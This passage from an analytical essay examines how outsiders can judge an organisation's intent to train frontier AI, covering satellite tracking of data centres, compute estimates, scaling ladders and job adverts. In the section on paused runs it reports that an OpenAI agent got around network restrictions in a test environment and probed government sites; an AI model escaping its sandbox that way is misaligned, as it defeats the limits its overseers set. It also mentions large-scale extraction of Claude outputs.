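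SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. But its criticism of the sample is sound, because a count of announcements will include many projects that were never likely to happen. The criticism is less fair to Sightline, which had predicted delays rather than cancellations. Sightline's first report covered 777 projects, and the firm had recorded nine cancellations.

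Both firms found that delays are worst among new and small builders, so an announcement from one of them with no power or customer should barely change an observer's judgment of intent. Sightline also found that builders often announce several projects at once and continue with whichever gets permits and power first. An observer who adds up the announcements may therefore count one intended data centre several times.

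Satellite images can help check a company's announcements about a data centre. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the announcement with images of the site, and one taken the day before confirmed that work had begun. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were missing, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images also ruled out the original opening date. In its April release, the company had already moved completion of the first phase to December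 2026.

Khazna was wrong about its schedule, but it was building. DataOne was also building, though it took ten or eleven months to deliver a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey that it had promised the AI cloud company Nebius in four. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus named Data City, of which 300 megawatts would open in 2026, but by June satellite images still showed no physical progress there. It is more useful to ask whether a builder has begun to spend money it can't get back than whether its project is on time, because all three projects would fail the second test.

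Even a well-funded builder can face long delays. Oracle plans a large campus in New Mexico that depends on a new gas pipeline. In March 2026 the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators later opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. The delay is very weak evidence about whether Oracle and its customer still want the site.

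### From cooling fans to chips

Once cooling equipment is in place, an outsider can estimate how much computing power a building can hold. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. It then applies these formulas:

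- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets and uses 1.14 for the IT overhead. For other chips, it uses 1.74 for the product of the server and IT overheads, based on the specifications of an Nvidia server.

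Epoch AI checked its model's estimate of cooling capacity against a permit for a building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite picture of the building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the usual industry conversion, every 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

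The Omaha check doesn't test the later steps, where more can go wrong. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power at peak is 1.2 times its IT power, and that its cooling capacity lies between the two, so the Omaha building's IT power could be anywhere from about 175 to 210 megawatts. To get from power to chips, Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from estimates of what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

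An estimate of a data centre's computing capacity depends heavily on which chips observers infer it contains. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power, chips that draw 1.2 kilowatts each and a combined overhead factor of 1.74 would hold about 48,000 chips. If each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, like Nvidia's B200, the building has about 120,000 H100-equivalents. If it is full of Huawei's less efficient chips, it has fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents.

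Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where it could check its cooling model against another source, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of the other figure. The model is probably somewhat less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same comparisons. The model can also fail badly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outside fans.

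Several independent sources are better than one. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

In late 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images could do little to track the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract. The study accepts that images can't show chips inside a building, but argues that they are still valuable for checking construction independently and for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results since then support the study on power capacity, though not on how much of that capacity is in use. Heim and Pilz were largely right about chips, since information on their type and number still comes mostly from sales estimates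 and company statements.

### The largest run a site allows

An estimate in H100-equivalents makes it possible to work out the largest training run that a site could do:

training compute = H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Chips never run at top speed for long, because they wait for data from memory and from each other. If they average 30% of top speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly less than the 5 × 10²⁶ that xAI probably used for Grok 4.

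| Site | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's or start-up's order | 4,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| Small AI data centre | 10,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| Large AI data centre | 100,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 92% |
| xAI's Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 10 times |

(Estimates of Colossus 2 range up to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The table uses the lower figure in Epoch AI's directory.)

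The figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is an H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. With more precise 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, and the ceiling for a three-month training run on 100,000 H100s falls to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could raise the ceiling by training for nine months instead, or by linking several sites.

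This calculation gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, because it assumes that one developer uses every chip on the site for a single run. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, an owner may lease some out, and the buildings on a site may not share a fast network. The calculation is therefore most useful for ruling out frontier training. If a site's limit is 4% of the compute needed to train a frontier model, its owner can't train one there, whatever it has announced. If the limit is ten times that amount, the owner could train one but may not intend to.

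### Huawei's site at Horinger

Outside the United States, permits and company documents are often harder to get, so an observer has to rely more on pictures. One of China's largest AI data centres belongs to the chip maker Huawei and stands at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each stage of its construction:

| Date | What had happened | H100-equivalents in operation |
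|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing began | 0 |
| June 2025 | First AI building running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second AI building running | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third AI building running | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth AI building expected to open | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 | Fifth AI building expected to open | 141,000 |

An observer who noticed the cleared land had 20 months' warning of the first building and almost three years' warning of the third. But cleared land doesn't show what the buildings will contain. The campus's three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, though those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concludes that the northern buildings are unlikely to house powerful AI chips and leaves them out of its estimate.

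Cottier and Bye also had to judge which buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, a blur that appears when the fans are turning as the satellite passes.

The cooling equipment on the four finished AI buildings suggested 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI reduced this figure because, according to one report, only about 76% of the racks in the area were in use. After also excluding the building that hadn't opened, it estimated 170 megawatts and about 113,000 Huawei chips. Nearly all of these were Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100.

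Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Running at 30% of top speed for 90 days, it could perform at most about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Across the confidence interval, that ceiling ranges from a third of Grok 4's training compute to 1.3 times as much. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the size of Colossus 2. Even the top of the range would make it only about an eighth of the size, so it is fairly safe to say that Horinger is much smaller.

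The pictures are much less informative about Huawei's intent. Huawei's documents indicate that the Horinger campus has servers designed for both training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think it probably serves many different customers. The campus is good evidence that Huawei expects demand for a lot of computing power, but not that it plans to train a frontier model there.

### What the count leaves out

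On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure had been about 15% in November 2025, when the database held only 13 American sites. The database now has 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the half missing from its database differs from the half it includes. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. A developer taking its first steps is more likely to be in a small or older building, where Epoch AI is least likely to find it.

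*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably identify only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The threshold is based on a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below it.

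The online retailer and the start-up would each need about 4 megawatts to run the 4,000 H100s they ordered, so both would fall below the limit. Satellites probably wouldn't show that either had bought chips, so they can't help an observer decide which of the two is serious.

Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, even very large sites probably can't be found reliably without a clue to their location, because the buildings are so generic. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements or other databases. It found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio by accident while looking for a Meta site.

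An organisation's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it isn't scaling, as in the earlier example where half of all clusters went unnoticed. The evidence is even weaker because the database often doesn't identify who uses a site.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

The owner of a building, the owner of the chips and the developer using the chips can be three different companies. Epoch AI therefore lists owners and users separately, and now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the chips at a large Chinese site only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. *Google Omaha* (Epoch AI) marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative, even though the permit confirmed the cooling capacity almost exactly.

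Knowing which developer will use the chips does not settle what it will use them for. Running a finished model to answer users' requests (inference) takes many of the same chips as training. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve its users, and has no current plan to train on them. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that will train its GLM models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The information about each project's purpose came from people familiar with it, not from anything visible at the sites. DeepSeek's purchase may also help it train, since moving users to the new chips would free its other ones.

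The clearest physical difference is in the network that connects the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on many groups of 128 H100s. Each group worked on different data, and after each batch, about every 6.2 seconds, all the groups had to combine their adjustments to the parameters. At 16 bits per adjustment, each group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes per batch, or 131 gigabytes a second.

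Training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic between groups of chips as serving users does. To serve users, each group can hold its own copy of the model, so only the users' text and the answers have to move in and out, at about 85 kilobytes a second. A buyer that only wants to serve users has little reason to pay for a fast network joining thousands of chips across many groups, so an order for one large, tightly networked cluster suggests that the buyer plans to train models. xAI and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, both built such clusters.

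New methods are weakening this evidence. Developers can let each group train alone for a while and then exchange compressed adjustments. If both changes cut traffic a hundredfold, each group needs only about 13 megabytes a second. That is still roughly 150 times as much as serving, but a much cheaper network can handle it. Developers may also come to spend most of a training budget on having existing models write data for new ones, which needs as little traffic as serving users. A loosely connected cluster would then be poor evidence that its owner isn't training.

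Outsiders rarely see the network because the cables and switches are indoors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that satellite images can even distinguish AI data centres from others. Huawei's Horinger site suggests that this is too pessimistic for sites with dense cooling, but dense cooling looks the same whether the chips are training models or serving them to users. Evidence about the network therefore has to come from suppliers, customers or the owner. VNET, for example, describes its Ulanqab campus as designed for large language models and training-related requests, but it has a commercial interest in that description because it is selling space there.

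A company that buys a cluster with a fast network for its own use gives much better evidence that it intends to train a large model than a cloud company that buys the same cluster to rent out. The cloud company may be paying for the fast network because it expects some of its customers to train models.

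## Small training runs

A developer that has just bought a cluster with a fast network usually starts by training a series of much smaller models on part of it, because a final run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a bad design choice would waste most of that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers want to know they have the right algorithm before they bet on a long, costly run. Small runs are among the earliest steps towards a frontier model, but they are also among the cheapest, so many organisations that will never train anything larger do them too.

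### Predicting a large run from small ones

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its error measures how far off its predictions are on text it hasn't trained on. No model can predict text perfectly, so some error remains however much compute the developer uses. The rest, called the reducible error, falls as compute increases, following the smooth curve that scaling laws describe.

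Suppose the start-up with 4,000 H100s wants to train a model using 10²⁶ operations and first trains three models using 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴. The errors below are invented, and the times assume that the chips run at 30% of top speed.

| Training compute | Reducible error | Time on 4,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.50 | 70 minutes |
| 10²³ | 0.40 | 12 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 0.32 | 5 days |
| 10²⁵ | 0.26 (predicted) | 7 weeks |
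| 10²⁶ | 0.20 (predicted) | 16 months |

The three small runs together take about 1.1% of the compute of the final one. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by a fifth, so the curve predicts about 0.20 at 10²⁶, and the start-up can decide whether a model that good is worth the money. An observer who saw the plan could infer that the start-up probably expects to get more chips, because few developers would accept a 16-month run.

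OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made the method widely known in 2023. The company had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes current practice in much more detail. Beam, the developer's first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion, the active ones, on each token. Before training it, Reflection AI trained a "ladder" of models with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, giving each the same number of training tokens per parameter. Compute therefore rises with the square of a model's size, so the 6-billion model needs about a fifteenth of the final run's compute and the 300-million model about a six-thousandth. Beam's error matched the prediction from the ladder.

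Developers also use the ladder to compare designs. For example, a new design might lower the start-up's reducible error at 10²⁴ operations from 0.32 to 0.30. The old design would have needed about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 0.30, so the change would help nearly as much as doubling the compute. Reflection AI tested every change to its data, design and numerical precision this way. It ignored differences in compute efficiency below 5%, which could come from chance variation between runs.

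The predictions are fragile because a developer can measure only the total error and has to infer how much of it is reducible. If the irreducible part is 1.00 in the example, the start-up measures 1.50, 1.40 and 1.32 and predicts 1.20 for the final run. If chance shifts the third measurement to 1.31, the same method predicts 1.16, but reaching 1.16 would take about 16 times the compute planned for the final run.

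Mistakes like this have misled the field. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that an influential 2020 study found developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data, while a 2022 study found the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice gave their models too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most for small models.

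### Choosing settings and finding faults

A training run has many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each step. Trying every combination of four values for each of five settings would mean training 1,024 models, far too many at full size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to tune a small "proxy" model and apply its settings to the large one, using rules for how they should change with size. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts an early demonstration in which researchers found settings for a model with 6.7 billion parameters by tuning one with 40 million. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

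A developer needs to train models of several sizes to test whether its settings transfer, since a slight mismatch may do no harm until the model is much larger. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a training method without the right rule for adjusting its learning rate was briefly competitive at intermediate sizes, but its compute efficiency eventually fell to 0.70 times the baseline's.

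A scaling study may need hundreds of runs at each model size. Lourie and colleagues found that only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law at all, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Their smallest models trained in under an hour on a single chip, so a university could run even this thorough search.

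Small runs also let a developer find faults before they can disrupt a large run. A developer that knows what the error should be at each point in a run can notice when the actual error drifts from it. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) describes a run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model in which a numerical fault made the error depart from the expected curve. In a frontier run, the same fault could waste weeks of work by tens of thousands of chips.

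### Which small runs point upwards

A small run is good evidence of intent to scale if some feature of it makes sense only as preparation for a larger one. Beam's ladder of small models had such a feature. Reflection AI planned to train Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens but had only 13.7 trillion tokens of unique data, so Beam would see much of its data more than once. A small model needs far fewer tokens and would normally never see a repeat. The company therefore limited the small models' data so that they repeated it as often as Beam would. That probably made the small models slightly worse, so a developer that wanted only a small model would have no reason to do it.

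Training code can also reveal a developer's intent to scale. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails on average once every five years. A two-week run on 500 chips would have about four failures, and an engineer could restart it by hand. A run on 50,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day, so it would need software that detects a failure and recovers within minutes. A developer that writes this software while still using 500 chips is almost certainly planning something bigger.

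Training a planned series of model sizes is weaker evidence of intent to scale, because academics do it too. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted curves to runs of up to 10²⁰ operations, which a single A100 could do in about four days at full speed, and predicted the error of larger runs to within 0.5%. Tests of whether training settings transfer between model sizes are weaker evidence for the same reason. The models in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) all had fewer than 59 million parameters, and the researchers published their code and the records of every run. Both studies resemble the start of a developer's series of increasingly large runs, but their purpose was to test the curve or the settings rule itself.

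Even a genuine scaling ladder, a series of training runs at increasing sizes, is evidence only of the next size its developer has in mind. *Summer-22B* (2026) describes learning-rate tests on models with 30 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, in preparation for a 22-billion-parameter video model. These tests were good evidence that a larger model was coming, but not that the developers meant to reach the frontier of general-purpose AI.

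Other small models have little to do with scaling. A model for phones has to fit in a phone's memory, so its developer works on one size and on compressing the model. An organisation that fine-tunes someone else's model, training it a little further for its own purposes, avoids the expensive run that a ladder prepares for. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model.

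Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is harder to interpret. If the larger model belongs to the same developer, that developer has already scaled at least that far. If it belongs to someone else, the developer may want a cheap product or may be trying to catch up. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese developer that trains its own large models, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

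### When the route is already mapped

How much a small run reveals also depends on how well researchers understand what comes after it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asks how to tell when a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could achieve AGI. Levin and Maas argue that money speeds up research only once scientists have divided the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. If the United States had spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, but by 1942 the route was clear. One sign they give that a field has reached this point is that researchers can reliably estimate how much performance will improve with more compute, data and training time.

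Levin and Maas were writing about governments and enormous budgets, but their reasoning extends to small runs. When researchers don't know how performance grows with compute, a small run mostly tests whether an idea works, and success doesn't show what to do next. Scaling laws now let a developer estimate what a run a hundred times larger would achieve and cost, so a small run is more likely to be the first stage of a plan than it was before. But the laws are public, so academics also do small runs to test them, and a newcomer can copy published recipes and skip some of the smaller runs. The laws also predict only a model's error, which isn't enough to establish a route to AGI.

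Levin and Maas also suggest watching for leading developers that suddenly seek far more money, since they have probably found a productive way to spend it. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that the route to AGI was still unclear. Their benchmark for a crash programme was about $80 billion a year, which they thought effectively beyond the means of private companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, roughly three times its 2025 budget. By this test, OpenAI now behaves as if it can see the route, though it could be wrong. The American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993, and Levin and Maas think it misjudged how near the goal was.

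### Experiments and final runs

If a ladder costs 1.1% of the final run, one might expect developers to spend most of their research compute on final runs. OpenAI did the opposite in 2024, and other developers do too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers. They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending from the documents both companies published before selling shares in January 2026:

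| Developer | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At OpenAI's ratio, the compute remaining after the final runs would be enough for about 800 ladders like the start-up's. Developers use this compute to test many ideas at many sizes, generate training data with existing models, and train models they never release.

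The estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips are idle more often during experiments, while a researcher fixes a bug or waits for the next run, so final runs probably take a larger share of operations than of spending.

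A developer's total compute can therefore make its next model look larger than it will be. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research and development compute at about $4.1 billion in 2025, based on press reports. If Anthropic divided that spending as these three companies did, its final runs that year cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion. The ceiling for a data centre can mislead in the same way. A developer that used 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year at 30% of top speed, and gave a tenth of the work to final runs, would have about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations for all of them, less than half the ceiling of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for a single 90-day run at the same site.

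How a developer splits its compute between experiments and final runs might reveal its ambition. Denain and Wu reasoned that a developer far behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's final-run share also drops to about 12% without its video models, and developers rarely disclose how they split their compute. The split therefore can't yet distinguish followers from developers that want to lead.

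Unreleased models complicate the accounting further. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Denain and Wu's method would leave such a model out of the final runs, however much compute its training took, so a low share for final runs can hide a very large run.

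### When pretraining is not the largest run

Ladders like the start-up's predict the results of pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, software scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This stage used to take so little compute that Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining.

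Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips in under four weeks. It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts. Reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining, so an observer who measured only pretraining would have missed more than half of the combined chip time.

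Beam's pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is less than 1% of what xAI probably used for Grok 4, and the total would be only about 2% even if reinforcement learning used the chips as intensively as pretraining did. Reflection AI describes Beam's reasoning as frontier-level. Even if that description is generous, a developer whose ladder leads to a modest pretraining run may have much larger ambitions.

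Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the final run for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who looked only at the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

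Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which moves spending from training to use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that both changes weaken laws that track developers by the scale of their pretraining, and expects many more companies to produce frontier models as a result. He relied partly on reports that pretraining was running out of good data, which look premature because frontier training compute is still growing about fivefold a year. His point about tracking doesn't depend on those reports. If a developer can follow a medium-sized pretraining run with months of reinforcement learning, the size of that run no longer indicates how much the developer plans to scale.

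Some reinforcement learning runs may be a separate series of scaling tests. Reflection AI found that Beam's abilities kept improving as the company added reinforcement learning compute, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that gives the same model two, four and eight times as much reinforcement learning, and records the gain each time, is probably trying to predict how much a far larger run would improve it.

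### Runs that stop

A frontier developer may interrupt its largest runs and go back to small ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models to check their behaviour and test its safeguards. These small runs were meant to show whether the large one would be safe, rather than how well the model would perform.

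On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again paused training and evaluation of its latest models. Five days earlier, one of its agents had got around the network restrictions in a test environment. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would not restart the affected run and planned to replace it with a new one.

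ChatGPT kept working during the pause, so its users would not have noticed it. Outsiders would probably have missed it too if OpenAI had not disclosed it, because a short gap in training looks much like the usual gap between runs. A pause is also poor evidence that a developer has given up. OpenAI planned its replacement run while it was still strengthening its safeguards, and it expected to pause again as its models improved.

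### How outsiders learn of small runs

Outsiders usually learn of small runs only from publications, leaks or cloud providers. A 10²² FLOP run that occupies 4,000 chips for 70 minutes can't be seen in satellite images and is too small to show up in estimates of total compute. According to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), models trained with between a thousandth and a hundredth of the compute of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 1% of the compute behind notable models released in 2023. The paper's data leave out many small models, but even several times that share would be hard to notice.

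Published ladders (series of small training runs of increasing size) are biased evidence of intent to scale, because universities want credit for their ladders and companies want to keep theirs from competitors. As an invented example, suppose that 9 of the 10 organisations that intend to scale train a ladder, and so do 10 of the other 190, most of them universities. If every ladder were visible, an organisation with one would have a 47% chance of intending to scale. If all 10 of the others publish their ladders but only one of the 9 does, an organisation with a published ladder has a 9% chance, not much above the base rate of 5%.

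Companies that publish their small training runs often wait until the large model is finished. Reflection AI described its series of smaller runs in the same report that introduced Beam, too late for anyone to use them to predict Beam.

Cloud providers could know much earlier. MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research and development, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its own. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and Heim and Koessler argue that it could confirm the amount of compute without revealing the customer's secrets. But a provider can't tell anything from one 70-minute job. It would have to look for a pattern, which is harder to see if the customer spreads a ladder over several providers. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about their customers, and some laws require developers to report planned runs only at sizes well above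 those of a typical ladder.

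## Hiring, publications and pilot products

A developer that keeps its small runs secret still has to advertise for engineers. Its job advertisements often name the exact skills the team lacks, and they appear well before a large run. They cost almost nothing to post, and papers, public statements and trial products are also cheap compared with a data centre. Even so, some job advertisements are good evidence of intent to scale, because few organisations with other plans have a reason to post them.

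### Counting AI job advertisements

Company accounts rarely list AI investment separately, so economists have measured it using job advertisements and career records. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) combined 180 million job advertisements with the job histories of 535 million people. They used the advertisements to identify skills that tend to appear alongside core AI skills such as machine learning, then looked for employees with those skills. Firms that invested more in AI by this measure grew faster. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) applies a simpler rule to about 10 million American advertisements from 2018 to 2024, counting any job that lists at least one AI skill as an AI role.

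Both methods assume that a company using AI has to hire specialists. *AI adoption and firm performance* justifies this by arguing that AI, unlike most information technology, has to be heavily tailored to each firm's needs and data. That is less true now that a company can rent or download a capable model.

These studies measure adoption, which is far more common than intent to scale. According to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, 5.7% of American firms had at least one job advertisement mentioning AI by November 2025, up from 2% in 2018. Suppose that 20 of a million hiring firms intend to scale (both numbers are invented). Even if all 20 post such advertisements, so do 56,980 other firms, and a firm that posts one has only about a 1 in 2,850 chance of intending to scale. The Hiring Lab also found that 1% of hiring firms posted almost 90% of the AI-related advertisements.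 If all 20 are in that 1%, a firm in that group still has only a 1 in 500 chance of intending to scale.

Many job advertisements that mention AI aren't for AI work. The Indeed Hiring Lab found some from restaurants that direct applicants to an automated hiring service, and others from employers that mention AI only because they use it to improve the application process.

### Jobs that mainly serve large training runs

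An observer learns more from what the job involves than from whether the advertisement mentions AI.

| Role | Who else hires for it |
|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | Any company with a product |
| Application engineer, who connects a model to a product | Nearly any company that uses AI |
| Engineer who fine-tunes models | Banks, retailers, hospitals |
| Cluster operations and networking | Cloud companies, very large websites |
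| Chip-level performance | Chip makers, companies that serve models to many users |
| Pretraining research | Universities, makers of specialised models |

Some engineering skills are worth paying for only at large scale. One is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Latent Space's *How to land a job at a frontier lab (on Pretraining)* describes notes by Vlad Feinberg in which kernel work is an important part of preparing for a pretraining job. If better kernels make a whole run 10% faster, they save about $45 million on a $500 million run and about $9,000 on a $100,000 run. Few organisations would hire a specialist to save $9,000. However, a company that spends $500 million a year answering users' questions has the same reason to hire one as a company doing the larger run, even if it never trains a model.

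Cluster jobs are ambiguous for a similar reason. OpenAI, advertising for a *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, asks for people who are comfortable with AI chips and large-scale networking and have run Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines. A cloud company could have written most of this advertisement, apart from the word "frontier". The same advertisement from an organisation that doesn't rent out computing would be much stronger evidence of an intent to scale.

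Advertisements for pretraining researchers are probably the strongest evidence of the six. In the invented example of 200 organisations, suppose that 80% of those that intend to scale advertise for pretraining researchers and 4% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and an advertisement raises the probability of intent from 5% to 51%. If all the organisations that intend to scale and 80% of the others advertise for application engineers, an advertisement for that role raises the probability only to 6%.

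Job advertisements can also reveal a developer's unannounced plans. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, used them to infer Chinese developers' strategies. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, advertised for someone to coordinate its use of public clouds and "self-built intelligent computing centers", which suggests that it was moving beyond rented computing. The sales jobs revealed less about ambition. Z.ai's were mostly for selling to businesses and those at Moonshot and MiniMax were mostly in marketing, but all three companies train large models.

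A developer can advertise many more sales jobs without losing interest in research. In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that sales and related jobs had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Assuming Anthropic's total openings doubled over that year, its openings outside sales would still have risen by two-thirds.

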